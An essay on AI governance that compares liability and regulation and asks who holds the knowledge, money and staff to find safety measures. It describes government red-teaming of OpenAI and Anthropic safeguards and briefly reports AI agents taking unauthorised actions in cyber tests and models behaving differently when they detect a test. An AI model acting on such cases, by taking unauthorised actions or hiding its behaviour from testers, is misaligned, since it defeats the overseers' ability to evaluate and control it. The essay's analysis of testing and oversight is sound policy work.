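# Who should find and deploy AI safety measures: comparing firms and regulators

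## The decision and the ideas it needs

The field of AI governance deals with the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI systems can harm people, and a recurring problem is how to divide the work of preventing that harm between private firms and public authorities. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable models and have inside knowledge of them, while public authorities can make rules that bind every firm at once. Lawyers and economists have argued for more than fifty years about the same division for cars, drugs and pollution, and most of the ideas a legislator needs for AI come from that debate.

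Suppose we learn that a chatbot can talk an amateur through some of the steps toward growing a dangerous pathogen. Who should look for a remedy, who should install it, and who should make everyone else install it?

It helps to treat finding, deploying and spreading safety measures as separate jobs. A safety measure is any change to an AI system, its testing or its use that lowers the chance or size of harm. *Finding* means discovering a measure that works without unacceptable drawbacks. *Deploying* means putting it into a working system and keeping it there. *Spreading* means getting it into the systems of firms that are slow, poor or unwilling. For the chatbot, finding might take months of experiments on whether removing some biology papers from the training data makes the model worse at medicine. Deploying is then an engineering task inside one firm. Spreading requires getting the measure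 adopted by a competitor that has never heard of the experiments, or that has heard of them and prefers the cheaper product.

An actor can be good at one of these jobs and useless at another. A firm with an excellent laboratory has no authority over its rivals, while a regulator with no laboratory can order forty firms to install a filter that one of them has shown to work. Similarly, the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), thinks prescriptive rules, which name the measure a firm must take, work well for making companies adopt established practices but poorly for making them search for new ones.

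A developer is the firm that trains an AI model. A deployer is the firm or person that uses a model in a product or task, such as a hospital that builds an appointment assistant on a model it rents. One company can be both. A regulator is a public body that can set or enforce binding rules. Public testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models but make no binding rules, so they can help find safety measures but can spread them mainly by persuasion.

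### Harm, care and liability

Suppose a lawnmower flings a stone over a hedge and injures someone walking past. This is third-party harm because the walker didn't make, buy or use the mower. A buyer who worries about his own feet can pay extra for a safer machine, but the walker has no chance to bargain. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal think tank's comments on liability and insurance, generally recommends letting developers, users and the firms between them divide liability by contract. It makes an exception for third-party harm because the victim has no contract with any of them. The exception is large for advanced AI because, as Weil (2024) observes in *The limits of liability*, most of the risk falls on outsiders, while developers and their customers collect most of the benefits.

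Care is what a firm spends or gives up to reduce the risk of an activity. For the mower, it is the price of a guard plus any sales the maker loses because the guard makes the machine heavier. Suppose an unguarded mower has a one in a thousand chance, over its life, of causing a $20,000 injury, so the expected harm is $20 per mower. Suppose also that an $8 guard would prevent the injury.

Under negligence, the maker is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* restates the American judge Learned Hand's numerical version of this rule, under which a defendant breaches the duty of care by leaving out a measure that costs less than the expected harm. The guard costs $8 and prevents $20 of expected harm, so a maker that sells the mower without it is negligent. If the maker fits the guard and a freak stone gets through anyway,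 the walker bears the loss. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm it causes no matter how much care it took. It still has reason to fit the guard, because spending $8 saves it $20 in expected damages.

So in this simple case the two rules produce the same guard, but a court needs to know more to apply negligence. The economist Steven Shavell (2008) writes in *Liability for Accidents* that under negligence a court must work out how much care was right and observe how much the firm took, whereas under strict liability it need only observe the harm. He adds that negligence is the dominant rule in practice and that the law keeps strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. The difference in what a court must know is small for a mower, but for an AI model, a court applying negligence would have to decide what kind of testing a novel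 system needed and for how many weeks, and the engineers who built it may not agree on that.

Liability works through the prospect of a lawsuit after someone gets hurt. Under regulation before the event, an authority orders every maker to fit a guard and fines any maker that does not, even if no stone has ever hit anyone. But somebody in the authority must already know about guards. LawAI raises this objection to prescriptive rules for AI, and to regimes that require official approval, because both depend on policymakers identifying specific precautions early, while the field's best practices are still forming. Some regulation requires the authority to know less. Management-based regulation, for instance, makes a firm analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

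### The cheapest cost avoider

When several people could each have prevented an accident, the standard economic answer is that the cheapest cost avoider should pay for it. This is roughly whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. The idea goes back to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which gives an odder and more useful definition. Suppose the cost of the accident falls on an arbitrary person, who then looks for someone to bribe into behaving differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party most worth bribing. In the mower case, the walker could wear padding, the owner could rake the lawn before every cut, and the maker could fit an $8 guard, so the bribe should go to the maker.

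The idea has already entered AI policy. A European Union expert group said in a 2019 report that losses from emerging digital technologies should fall on the cheapest cost avoiders or on those who can insure most cheaply, according to *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022).

To identify the cheapest avoider, somebody has to know what avoiding the accident would cost each party, and for a new technology perhaps nobody does. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish version of a *Yale Law Journal* article, proposes a test that does not require the court to know these costs. The court asks which party was in the better position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer, rather than whether avoiding the accident was worth the money. It then leaves the loss with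 that party and lets it make the comparison.

They support their case with an example in which an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under Hand's test, combined with the traditional rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution because either the victim will spend the $50 or the court will find the victim careless for not spending it. The victim therefore spends the $50, which prevents the accident but costs $45 more than necessary. Similarly, a hospital might pay staff to check every output of an AI model because the developer left out a much cheaper fix.

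More fundamentally, they argue that almost any rule would work with perfect foresight, including a reversed Hand test or orders from an all-knowing accident agency. In practice, the choice between rules depends on how much information costs each party, what stops people from acting on it, how much it costs to shift losses, and whether the parties actually bear the costs the law assigns to them.

The article's examples carry over to AI surprisingly well for 1972. One is a product that very rarely causes a user to lose a leg. A warning does little good because users can't tell whether they are at risk, whereas the manufacturer can look for a safer product or develop a test that identifies the people at risk. Once such a test exists, the party best placed to bear the loss may change. If the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes, a user who has taken the test is now best placed to choose.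 If it is the only drug that will save the user's life, the manufacturer is still better placed to bear the loss, because knowing the risk is of little use to someone who can't refuse the drug. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's lawnmower example, a warning against mowing among stones should not free the maker from liability to passers-by, because makers know that people will mow there. A developer's terms of use that forbid some common and foreseeable misuse are much like that warning.

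Calabresi and Hirschoff concede in a footnote that the party best able to make the comparison is not always the party best able to act on it, and that one then has to weigh the advantages of each. This footnote matters more for AI than much of the article's main text, because the party that can find a safety measure may not be the one that can deploy it. A public testing institute might discover a dangerous behaviour that the developer missed and still have no power to change the model. A deployer can immediately cut off a model's access to its customers' payment records, even if it doesn't know how likely the model is to misuse them.

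Making one party liable can fail even when that party is clearly the cheapest avoider. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows the other's costs and so neither can tell whom the court will blame. When one takes care, that also protects the other from liability, so each has a reason to do less, and together they take too little care. A fine for breaking a rule of conduct removes this problem because it falls on whoever broke the rule, whether or not an accident happens. As Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge, this assumes an ideal regulator, free for example from capture by private interests. The result also assumes that the parties cannot talk to each other beforehand. I therefore expect it to apply less to a developer and a large corporate customer, who can talk and sign contracts, than to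 a firm that publishes a model for anyone to download and never learns who is running it.

AI supply chains often involve more than two parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists data providers, model providers, application developers, deployers, tool suppliers and human supervisors. It warns that if several of them can reduce a harm, any party the rule exempts from liability will invest too little in doing so. Its example is an employee who approves the last step and faces liability for an error caused by someone else's badly designed memory system. It also claims that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately, which seems too strong. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, although only in discrimination cases over consequential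 decisions that an automated system materially influenced. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a broader criterion that considers both each actor's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy the harm afterwards. Resources matter because the party best able to prevent a catastrophe may be a small start-up that could not pay for the damage.

### Shavell's four determinants

Answering Calabresi's question identifies a party, but does not settle whether the threat of a lawsuit or an order from an authority is the better way to get that party to act. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine this: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what the system costs to run. These factors make a good checklist, but for AI they do not all favor the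 same approach.

On the usual view, if a firm knows more than the authority, it makes sense to hold the firm liable for the harm and let it choose the safety measure. Weil argues that agencies are poorly placed to understand frontier AI compared with the laboratories that train it, and LawAI says that AI companies are often the best placed to identify cost-effective measures. Both are arguing for liability, and neither claim covers every risk. Weil himself stresses that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a firm can know far more than its regulator and still not know enough to make its systems safe.

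Firms' limited ability to pay favors regulation, at least for the worst harms, because a rule that applies before the event does not depend on whether the firm could pay for the disaster. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) treats this as a realistic condition for companies as well as individuals. A developer with $10 billion in assets and a system that might do $1 trillion of damage can lose at most one hundredth of the damage, so it has too little reason to take care and too much reason to proceed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong empirical evidence of this effect from environmental liabilities. Weil notes that in an AI catastrophe there might not even be a functioning court to award damages.

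The chance of a suit varies widely across AI harms. Weil expects many of them to be easier to trace to a particular system and company than climate damage is to a particular polluter. But some have no plausible defendant. In his example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, OpenAI responds to the competition by taking less care, and an OpenAI system then hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable. Tracing is also harder when many firms contributed to an opaque system, which Li and colleagues treat as one of the central problems in AI liability. Small harms can also escape liability. Shavell describes a harm that is smaller than the cost of going to court, even though a precaution costing a hundredth as much as the harm would prevent it. Victims don't sue, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. The same applies when a chatbot overcharges a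 million customers by a few dollars each, unless they can sue together.

Administrative cost is the hardest of the four to judge. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Those figures describe accident law in general, and highly technical AI cases could well cost more. But liability costs arise only once harm has occurred, while an inspectorate must pay people to review the files of models that never cause harm.

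From the same checklist, Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. AI poses both kinds of risk. If a shopping assistant orders the wrong boiler, that is an ordinary accident, with a dissatisfied customer and a defendant who can pay. In the pathogen case, the damages would be too large to pay, and the culprit might be impossible to trace. It therefore seems a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole should fall under liability or regulation. The checklist applies to one risk at a time, and even a single risk may call for both, since Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using them together is generally advantageous.

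For any particular risk, it makes sense to begin with knowledge, because a remedy must be found before anyone can install it. Resources come next, since turning a suspicion into a tested measure takes staff, money and computing power. Speed is third, since a remedy for last year's model may not fit this year's. Motive comes last, because a firm that is ahead on the first three may still profit from leaving the risk alone. Nobody can calculate whether liability or a fixed rule would leave less harm without rough answers on all four, and the choice of rule should wait for that calculation.

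## Find out who holds the knowledge

Any one safety measure depends on several separate facts, and different organisations tend to hold them, so there is no useful general answer to whether firms or governments know more about AI. It works better to take a single proposed measure, list what somebody would need to know before installing it, and identify who knows each item.

The proposal to remove some biology papers from the pathogen chatbot's training data is plausible, but whoever approves it has to know quite a lot. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this kind of filtering kept models from learning about biological threats. However, it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and large datasets are expensive to filter without mistakes.

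| What somebody has to know | Who holds it now | How someone else could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps an amateur finds hard, and so which papers matter | Biodefence scientists, some of them in government and under secrecy rules | A list of warning signs that gives away no secrets |
| Whether those papers are in the training data | The developer | Disclosure or inspection |
| What the model will say with its safeguards off | The developer | Access to an unguarded version |
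| What users actually ask about pathogens | The developer, or a deployer that keeps its own logs | Summaries or invented examples, since the logs are private |
| What the removal costs in money and in worse medical answers | Nobody, until the developer runs the experiment | The developer's results |
| Whether other firms' models have the same weakness | A public institute that tests several of them | Pooled test results |
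| Whether the gap will still matter once models can look papers up for themselves | Nobody | More research |

The developer appears in the table more often than anyone else, which is the usual reason for leaving the job to firms. But the measure can fail for lack of the knowledge in the first row alone, because a developer that removes the wrong papers makes its model worse at medicine without making it safer.

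The table has a third column because one party can sometimes get knowledge from another. A regulator that lacks a developer's test results can demand them if the law allows it. But no one can get an answer to the last row by demanding it.

### Weil's case for the firms

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that AI companies are "best positioned" to identify measures that protect third parties. In his examples, a firm can change its system's high-level architecture, or invest more in research on making models do what their makers intend (alignment) and on working out what happens inside them (interpretability). It can also test a new model before release, perhaps by letting large numbers of its own staff use it first.

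Two of his reasons are the familiar ones about knowledge: governments have limited expertise in AI risk and would struggle to name the right precautions in advance. His other reasons concern incentives. A firm that has met every rule on a list has little reason to do more, and a firm whose product has passed an approval process has little reason to keep looking for dangers. The incentive reasons may well be right, but a firm with good reason to look for dangers may still not find them.

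His examples also differ in strength. The cost of a new architecture is a convincing one, because nobody outside a firm can say what that cost would be. Alignment and interpretability research, which is a way of searching for measures, is less convincing because universities do it too, although Bengio and colleagues note that independent researchers often lack the computing power to study training as effectively as company staff can. Testing is the weakest example, because outsiders can test a model if they have access to it.

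Outside bodies have supplied things that safety measures could not do without, and have found dangers that firms had overlooked, which casts doubt on Weil's claim.

### The nuclear classifier

In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does. This one sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), this is difficult because a company can't easily tell a legitimate researcher asking about nuclear science from somebody who wants to build a bomb.

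In Anthropic's account of the work, NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming its model, Claude, in a secure environment, attacking it as an adversary would. They then listed indicators that separate conversations about weapons development from those about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a working classifier.

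Testing the classifier was harder, because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could share its best evidence. Anthropic therefore took some example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some alarming and some innocent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes, and they repeated the test. Because the prompts were invented, the NNSA could check the classifier's results without opening its files, and Anthropic didn't have to share users' messages.

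In this preliminary test, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

If every error was a missed harmful prompt, then harmful prompts must have made up about 73% of the test, since 5.2% of 73% gives the overall error rate of 3.8%. Out of 300 prompts, that is roughly 220 harmful and 80 harmless. No false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is a good result, but by the usual statistical standard it is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

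Far fewer than three-quarters of real conversations are harmful. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then produce about a thousand false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones. So the 96% figure shows that the classifier had learned the NNSA's distinctions, but it doesn't show much about how the classifier would do on live traffic.

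Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The NNSA could hardly have caught this problem, because it could not see what ordinary users were talking about that month.

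The classifier also flagged test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and someone really working on a weapon would presumably try to make their prompts look harmless.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts the premise of the exercise. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* reports that she calls Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to protect.

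This is a serious objection, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. One possible reply is that a model that has never read a secret might still be useful, by gathering scattered public material and explaining it to someone who couldn't have managed alone. The NNSA's red-teamers spent a year in a good position to learn whether Claude can do that to a dangerous degree, but Anthropic didn't report their findings in its announcement. The NNSA knows which answers would matter, Anthropic can check what went into the training data, and outsiders have to take the danger on trust. If Khlaaf is right, the classifier might still be of some use for spotting people who keep asking about nuclear weapons, but that would be a much smaller benefit than the one Anthropic advertises.

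The case partly supports Weil's claim. Anthropic was clearly the right party to build the classifier, fit it into Claude and deal with the false alarms. But it could not have written the indicator list with the NNSA's authority, because even the threat of ruinous damages would not give it the right to read classified files. The NNSA can also offer the same list to every developer. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but other firms did not have to adopt it.

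### What public testers found at OpenAI

The NNSA brought knowledge that no AI company could lawfully have collected. The OpenAI case is in some ways harder for Weil's argument to explain, because outsiders found faults in the firm's own products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two collaborations. In one, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unreported security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session.

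CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. After further analysis, its team found a way past those protections by combining conventional software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents. The demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a different task. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in both ChatGPT Agent and the model GPT-5. OpenAI gave it a great deal to work with:

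- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the models without some of their usual guardrails
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option of switching off particular protections, so that testers could probe the others one at a time

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have kept interrupting the testers. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering changes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, or further training for the classifiers. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal attack now required sophisticated techniques,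 and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they finished.

The public testers found these things even though, by OpenAI's count, its biological safeguards received over 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns. More hours from people who think alike may only find the same faults again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the government teams with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). One of the teams' findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

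Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to publish and are unlikely to publicize a collaboration that went badly, though NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the work led to concrete security improvements. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how exposed the public was, because UK AISI had tools and information that a real attacker would lack.

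Still, Weil's claim that firms are "best positioned to identify mitigations" needs narrowing. Finding a safety measure involves noticing a weakness and then devising a remedy, and the claim seems about right for remedies but too strong for weaknesses. In these cases, CAISI and UK AISI noticed the weaknesses and OpenAI devised the remedies. It's hard to see who else could have devised them, since choosing between an engineering change and more classifier training requires knowing how each would affect the rest of the product.

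### Access that depends on permission

Both institutes worked under voluntary agreements and saw what the companies chose to show them. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits the quality of its evaluations to in-depth access, including access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Anthropic also found that deeper access let government testers target likely weak points instead of searching without guidance. Government testers therefore know a lot about a model if its developer wants them to, and perhaps not much otherwise.

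Events in 2026 showed how quickly a developer can withdraw permission to test its models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release that September. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, most of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. It had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards for those tests. Neither side has linked the refusal to that report. UK AISI could still examine the model after its release, but that would be too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

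Later that month, the US government was the obstacle. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a *Politico* report relayed in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI presumably had the same experts throughout.

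American testers have better access to American firms, but outsiders can't easily judge how the testers use it. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If political staff can influence what the centre says in public, a regulator or court would have to treat its silence about a model with some caution.

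### What governments cannot see and what nobody knows

Bengio and colleagues distinguish knowledge that exists but stays inside the firm from knowledge that doesn't exist yet. This distinction is useful for filling in the list.

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems they found during development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this information to themselves. They have legitimate reasons to do so, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so outsiders who study only public products miss the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test for emerging risks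 and which safety measures work.

The developer's knowledge has gaps too. One general-purpose model may be used in health care, finance and education products, and its developer can't easily track them all. Cloud providers, hosting platforms and deployers each see part of what happens, and they share little with one another. A developer also can't examine its rivals' models. Separately built models may share weaknesses, which a tester with access to several of them is better placed to notice. CAISI and UK AISI have both tested safeguards at OpenAI and at Anthropic, so they can at least begin to make such comparisons. Their confidentiality agreements determine whether they may warn one firm about a flaw they found at another.

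Some things about AI models are unknown even to their developers. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and they often can't trace why it gave a particular answer. They can't offer the numerical guarantees that engineers in older safety-critical industries often must provide. Test results can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet their scores on standard tests were much the same. A regulator who had only those scores would have missed the problem. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, so a developer's test results may not show how its model behaves in real use.

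Forced disclosure therefore helps only when firms know something that regulators don't. Several jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have begun to require more transparency and incident reporting, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say how useful the rules will be. In October 2026 an American task force added that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such rules would not have been enough to reveal the problem with the warm but unreliable chatbots, because somebody would first have had to invent a better test.

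### Where the list goes wrong

The most common misuse of such a list is probably to read a firm's silence as good news. A developer that reports no danger may have looked hard and found none, but it may also have looked badly, found something and kept quiet, or never looked. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape red teams, especially teams with limited access or resources. For example, CAISI's team would have recorded the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent as harmless if it had stopped at its first judgement.

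Suppose that three models in ten have a certain dangerous flaw. When a model has the flaw, a tester with shallow access finds it one time in five, and a tester with deep access finds it four times in five. A clean report from the shallow tester lowers the chance that the model has the flaw from 30% to about 26%, while one from the deep tester lowers it to about 8%. If nobody tested and the firm says nothing, the chance stays at 30%, but silence should raise it if firms publish good results more readily than bad ones. So a clean report should always include a note of what the tester could see.

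Expertise in one row doesn't necessarily carry over to the others. The NNSA is an authority on weapons, but not on how Claude's users talk about the news. An agency that set the classifier's sensitivity without seeing real traffic could easily cause so many false warnings that people miss the real ones. Likewise, a developer that understands its own training code may not understand pathogens.

The entries go out of date as well. "UK AISI has seen this model without its safeguards" may be true of one version but not the next, so each entry needs a date and a model name. A developer filling in the list alone will leave out the questions it didn't think of, which may be the important ones. A sensible precaution is for the developer and an outside tester to write separate lists and then compare them, starting with any row that appears on only one.

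## Compare staff, money and computing power

Probably no public testing institute could train a frontier model on its present budget, but testing one is much cheaper. Some kinds of search for a remedy are also much cheaper than training, now that AI agents can run the experiments. These lower costs weaken the usual assumption that leading developers can pay for the experiments needed to fill in such a list and public bodies can't.

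### What the public bodies have

| | Resources in 2026 | What governments or advocates want to add |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff, priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion | £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI | About $15 million for the fiscal year | A rise to $28 million in fiscal 2027, or to nearly $100 million a year |
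| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit | At least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 |

The figures in the first cell of the British row come from UK AISI itself. The £1.5 billion is the value of a national computing programme to which UK AISI has priority access. Other researchers also use the programme, and the sum is not part of UK AISI's budget. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports the extra £120 million. If the government spread it over four years, it would raise the annual budget by almost half.

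CAISI has much less money, although most of the leading developers are in the United States. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urges the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to prioritize NIST's funding. The think tank IFP puts the figure at $15 million by including half of a two-year federal loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. The $28 million in NIST's plan for 2027 would therefore pay for roughly the minimal version. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. UK AISI's ordinary budget is already about $89 million at October's exchange rate.

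The EU AI Office is the only regulator of the three. It is part of the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and penalise them. Most of the people in the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but the rest of the office includes lawyers, economists and assistants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cites a target of 160 supervisors from a report by the organisation Pour Demain. Hiring that many may be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office, which has well over 100 responsibilities, recruited only 27 technology specialists in two rounds.

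### What the developers spend

A matching row for a developer would be hard to fill in even with access to its accounts, because much safety work is mixed with other development work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also be teaching it to follow harmless ones. One firm might count her whole salary as safety spending, while another might count none of it.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give a new team, called Superalignment, a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. But OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had, so outsiders couldn't work out how much the team should receive. The promise also excluded any computing power OpenAI secured later, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more.

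In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month that it had never received the promised share. Such a pledge would be worth more if it named a quantity and an outsider could check whether the company delivered it.

OpenAI and Anthropic will provide a British biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That maximum is about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, but the comparison still suggests that a large sum for a public body can be modest for a developer.

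### The spending that matters

Suppose a developer employs 500 people on safety, four of whom work on pathogens, while a public institute employs 100, fifteen of whom work on pathogens. Comparing total safety staff would not help anyone decide who should handle pathogen risk, because the institute has almost four times as many people working on it. The developer's four may still achieve more, since they can change the model.

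Testing a model also takes far fewer resources than building one. UK AISI runs simulated attacks in which a model tries to break into a company's network. One attempt using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A thousand attempts at the higher price would use about a thousandth of UK AISI's annual budget.

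However, a tester that cuts computing power too far can miss a successful attack. If a model needs 200 million tokens to find a way in, a tester that stops at 100 million will record a failure. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It advised reading every result alongside the amount of computing power used. A regulator comparing two firms' reports should therefore check that both gave their models the same computing budget.

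### A staffing estimate from 2024

To estimate how many people a public body would need to do this properly, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at who checks firms in other industries. It compared nine inspection and auditing regimes, nearly all American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

Public bodies tended to do more of the checking themselves where the risks were uncertain, a failure could badly hurt outsiders, firms' claims were expensive to verify, and the evidence was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination criticality. In their procedure for AI, they first ask how critical a check is. For highly critical checks, they put independence first and choose a public body or an auditor appointed by one. For less critical checks, they ask who already has the staff, skills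 and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Finally, they pick the auditor whose strengths fit the check.

Who should run a safety check depends on the kind of check. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take a direct part in tests that examine a model's inner workings for national security risks. They would leave standard question-and-answer tests and most reviews of a firm's management to private auditors under public supervision. This seems sensible, although their evidence shows how governments have divided the work, not which divisions prevented the most harm. Their comparison gives badly designed regimes as much weight as good ones.

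Stein and colleagues estimated staffing needs for AI by dividing the number of public employees who do comparable work in each industry by the industry's revenue, then multiplying by the $25 billion revenue of American generative AI in 2024. Aviation had about 1,800 such employees and $63 billion in revenue, which gives roughly 720 people for AI. Medical devices give about 160. Nuclear cybersecurity gives between 1,250 and 2,000, but that range is extrapolated from a staff of just 36. They concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people if AI proved to be as critical as these industries.

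This method is rough, as they admit. If AI revenue doubled while the number of developers and models stayed the same, the method would double the estimate of inspectors needed. Their other estimate adds up the work task by task and is more useful for planning a team. They thought one to three people could run standard benchmarks on a model in a week, while a month of expert red-teaming might take 10 to 100 people if the risks were high. At those rates, UK AISI's 100 technical staff could run one to ten of these red-teaming exercises at once, if they did nothing else.

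Pay affects how quickly a public body could recruit deep-learning engineers. Stein and colleagues cite average market salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for these engineers, compared with about $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst. Leading developers can presumably offer their best engineers far more than the average, so a civil-service pay scale that attracts other inspectors may not attract them.

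### What UK AISI could measure by December 2026

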